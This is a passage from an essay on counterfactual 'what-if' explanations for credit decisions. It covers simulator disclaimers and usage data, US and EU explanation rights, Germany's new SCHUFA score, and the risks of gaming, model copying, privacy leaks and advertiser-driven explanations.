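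The providers promise little about accuracy. FICO's *Terms of Use* describe the results of its consumer simulator as approximations that hold "if your situation is reasonably typical and if everything else stayed the same". The second condition is the same assumption that often makes counterfactuals unreliable as advice. FICO adds that it makes no credit decisions, and in its guide for mortgage professionals it forbids them to use simulated scores in evaluating credit. An applicant has to carry out the plan, wait for the bureaus to update her file and apply with whatever score results. A simulated score gives her none of the protection that GAM Coach's signed receipt would offer if a bank agreed to honor it.

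### What the providers' figures show

The FICO, Experian and Capital One documents contain disclaimers but no error rates. A provider could calculate an error rate by finding users who made the changes they had simulated and comparing their predicted scores with their actual scores a few months later.

In *TruEmpower Education and Engagement*, TransUnion reports that 29% of people who used its credit simulator went on to open a new card, compared with 16% of those who did not. For car loans, the figures were 24% and 8%.

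The simulator may not have caused these differences, because people who plan to borrow have more reason to try it. Suppose that 60% of people who plan to get a card open one, compared with 10% of everyone else. If 38% of simulator users and 12% of non-users had such plans, then 29% of users and 16% of non-users would open a card even if the simulator changed nobody's decision.

TransUnion's *CreditView Product Module*, a page for British businesses, says that 28% of users completed "the simulated action", compared with 16% of people who did not simulate. The comparison is hard to interpret because people who never used the simulator had no simulated action to complete.

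Figures on credit scores are no more conclusive. TransUnion says that 23% of the people who used its credit-education dashboard raised their scores by more than 40 points, but gives no figure for similar people who didn't use it. *Study shows consumer credit education can change credit behavior* (Monte, 2013) reports that users of an Experian service improved their average score from 684 to 705. That service included one-on-one guidance as well as simulation, so the simulator may have contributed little.

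None of these figures covers people who used a simulator to prepare a new application after a lender rejected them. A new card does at least mean that an issuer approved an application, which the laboratory studies cannot show, but the issuer might have approved it even without the simulator.

### What a refused applicant is owed in the United States

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles people who are refused credit to the specific principal reasons for the decision. Lenders typically answer with reason codes. Under the official commentary on Regulation B, which implements the Act, a lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. A lender may cite "length of residence" without telling the applicant that hers was too short or how many more years would have been enough. She then faces the same uncertainty as the career counsellors who had only reason codes.

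The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, said in guidance from 2022 and 2023 that lenders must give specific reasons even when a complex algorithm made the decision. Such guidance can change when the Bureau's leadership changes, but the Act itself requires lenders to give reasons.

### The European right to an explanation

European law comes closer to mentioning counterfactuals. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union considered the case of CK. A mobile-phone company had refused her a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet, yet the information Dun & Bradstreet gave her suggested that her credit standing was very good.

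The Austrian court appointed an expert to work out what CK would need to check the explanation. The expert's list included her data, the mathematical formula, the value she had received for each factor, and the intervals within which different data get the same value. Someone with the necessary skill could use this information to build their own what-if tool.

The Court of Justice held that the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. It also held that a complex formula does not meet this standard because it is not concise and intelligible. According to the Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), it "could in particular be appropriate" to tell the person how far different data would have led to a different result.

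Under that wording, counterfactual information is one suitable way to explain a decision, but it is not compulsory. The wording also does not address whether the person could make the change. From "You would have got the contract if you were ten years older", CK would learn how the assessment had used her age, but not how to get a phone. This might be acceptable because, on the Court's reasoning, the main purpose of the right is to let people express their view of an automated decision and contest it. A feature nobody can change may be the most useful one to know about for that purpose.

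A company cannot avoid the duty simply by calling its model a trade secret. It has to show the disputed information to the data-protection authority or a court, which then weighs the company's interests against the person's.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to a clear and meaningful explanation of a high-risk AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. High-risk systems include those that assess people's creditworthiness. The article applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right, so in many credit cases the GDPR may matter more.

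It is unclear when Article 86 takes effect. The original date was 2 August 2026. An amendment that came into force a few days earlier moved most of the Act's Chapter III obligations to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, which suggests that its date did not move. But the right exists only for high-risk systems, and the rules that define them are in Chapter III. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* describes the new date as applying to the systems themselves, including those that control access to essential services. A lender could therefore argue that it has no obligations under Article 86 until December 2027.

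The American duty, the GDPR as the Court interprets it, and Article 86 all let an institution answer with a fixed text. None requires anyone to offer a tool in which applicants can change values, lock features or ask for another suggestion.

### Germany's simpler score

Germany has gone further towards a score that people can work out for themselves. SCHUFA, the country's largest credit bureau, used to offer a simulator that asked seven questions and returned a rough rating, according to its guide to the tool. In March 2026 it introduced a new score that uses 12 criteria instead of about 100 and is meant to be easy for consumers to follow.

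vzbv's *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026), a report by the federation of German consumer organisations, collects complaints from the first three months. One person could not see which factors had lowered his score or how he might improve it. Others objected that they lost points for switching to a cheaper bank or electricity supplier. Some said they felt forced to base such decisions on the score. Another person, who wanted to correct the recorded age of his address, was told to supply an official certificate at his own expense.

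The federation selected striking cases, so they cannot be used to estimate how common these problems are. Still, they show that some people lack a usable plan even when the criteria are published. A customer who knows that changing banks lowers his score can stay with his bank, but he then gives up a cheaper account and becomes no better at paying his bills.

SCHUFA also has models other than the one behind its published score, including a separate score for mortgages, according to an investigation by the broadcaster NDR and the newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung* (summarised in Hesse (2026), *Neuer Schufa-Score*). As with the American simulators, a person may therefore improve the score she can see when her lender uses a different one.

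The courts and the legislature have both pressed for more disclosure. ntv's *Auskunft über Schufa-Score* (2026) reports that on 21 October 2026 Germany's Federal Court of Justice sent four cases about SCHUFA's explanations back to a court in Dresden. taz's *Urteil des Bundesgerichtshofs* (2026) summarises the ruling as giving consumers a right to information when the score puts a contract at risk. Schaaf's *Schufa* (2026) reports that since 20 November SCHUFA has also had to disclose the strongest influences on its score. Such a list resembles American reason codes more than a counterfactual.

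### Gaming the score

One reason institutions don't give applicants free use of a model is that people may find changes that raise their scores without making them better borrowers. Experian's explanation of why scores vary includes a mild example. A card balance looks low if a lender checks just after the customer has paid her bill, and high if it checks just before. She can improve her score by paying a week earlier, even though she spends and repays the same amount.

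This is the defiant case from the theory of recourse. A lender could leave such features out of the tool, as the GAM Coach paper suggests for opening extra credit cards. The applicant would not learn that the feature affects the decision, which she might need to know to contest it. A lender could instead drop the feature from the model, but the model would lose some accuracy if the feature helps to predict repayment among people who are not trying to manipulate it.

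### Copying the model

Every answer from a what-if tool also reveals something about the model. If the tool displays scores, a competitor can copy the lender's formula, 2 × income − 3 × debt, by making the same one-unit edits that an applicant could use to learn it. Copying this formula takes three queries, including the starting case, and copying one with 30 weighted features would take 31.

If the tool reveals only approvals and rejections, the competitor has to search for the boundary between them. She can locate it to within $1,000 on an income scale of $100,000 in seven queries by repeatedly halving the interval. If the tool gives her the nearest counterfactual, she doesn't need to search, because that point lies exactly on the boundary.

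Some distance formulas reveal even more. With the sum of squared changes, the nearest counterfactual for the rejected applicant was to earn about $4,600 more and owe about $6,900 less. Those amounts are in the ratio 2 to 3, the same as the weights in the lender's formula, because the shortest route to a straight boundary, measured this way, always meets it at a right angle. A competitor who knew which distance the tool used could work out the lender's entire approval rule from one answer. With the plain sum of changes, which suggested only a debt cut, the competitor would need a second answer. A neural network would take far more answers, because each one describes only a small stretch of a curved boundary.

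Limiting the number of queries as a defence would also restrict ordinary users, who need many. The median participant in the GAM Coach study went through 15 plans, in three rounds of five. Fifteen varied points on the boundary are enough to determine the approval rule of a formula with 15 weighted features. A cap low enough to protect such a formula would have stopped a typical user before she found a plan she liked, and a competitor could get round it by opening several accounts.

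Another defence is to round the answers. If the tool rounded each change up to the next $5,000, it would tell the applicant to earn $5,000 more and owe $10,000 less. The ratio of the two changes would no longer match the weights. She would have to pay off about $3,100 more debt than necessary, but her score would be 6 instead of exactly 5, which would give her some protection if the lender retrained its model. Of the defences here, this one seems the most likely to help the user as well as the lender.

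### Revealing other people's data

Tools that return existing cases create a privacy problem when the public can use them. The What-If Tool's counterfactual is a real record, which is harmless when a developer is examining data she already has. If a bank offered the same search to the public, a rejected applicant would see another customer's file. Removing the name might not be enough, because a 52-year-old vet with four children may be easy to recognise in a small town, and the record would also contain his income and debts.

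Someone who wanted this information could look for it by entering the details she knew about the vet and asking for the nearest approved case. To guard against this, the bank could refuse to show any combination of values shared by fewer than, say, ten customers. The nearest combination that passed this test would often be further from the applicant's own values, so applicants would often get more demanding suggestions, and those with unusual circumstances might get none.

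A tool that constructs its counterfactuals does not disclose complete customer records, but it still depends on a model trained on customers' data. If the model has fitted individual cases too closely, its answers can reveal something about those customers. Training the model to depend less on any one customer reduces this risk but can make its predictions less accurate.

Users also reveal information to the provider. A person who simulates a mortgage shows that she may want one, which is valuable to mortgage sellers.

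### Selling through suggestions

On its British page, TransUnion advertises its simulator to businesses partly as a way to "identify high-intent moments", when customers are exploring a credit decision and a company can make a timely offer. The higher rate of new cards among simulator users is a selling point for card issuers, whether or not the cards were good for the people who opened them. Experian's guide says that opening an account just to improve one's credit mix is generally not advisable.

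Greene, Martens and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic Explanations as Ad Opportunities*, extend the idea to explanations in general. They suggest that consumer tools are rare because nobody has found a way to make money from them, and they propose an "explanation platform" on which advertisers bid to appear beside an explanation. In their hiring example, an applicant learns that she would have been invited to an interview if her CV had included the programming language Python, and a company that teaches Python would pay well to reach her as she reads this.

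Such advertising could pay for explanations that people would otherwise not get, and a relevant course might help the applicant. But Greene and colleagues warn that it could undermine the purpose of explaining. They define a spam explanation as one with unnecessary features added to make it worth more to advertisers. A proper counterfactual includes only the changes a person needs to make to get the decision she wants. If owing $10,000 less is enough to get a loan, a lender that adds "and complete a financial course" to attract advertisers is giving a spam explanation, because the applicant does not need the course to get the loan.

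She could catch this kind of padding by removing the course in a what-if tool and running the model again. The same test would not reveal a subtler bias. In the loan example, one distance formula leads to advice to cut debt, and another leads to advice to get a raise. The first would attract bids from firms that refinance debts, and the second from firms that sell career training. The lender could choose whichever formula brought in the higher bids and still give advice that was correct about the model.
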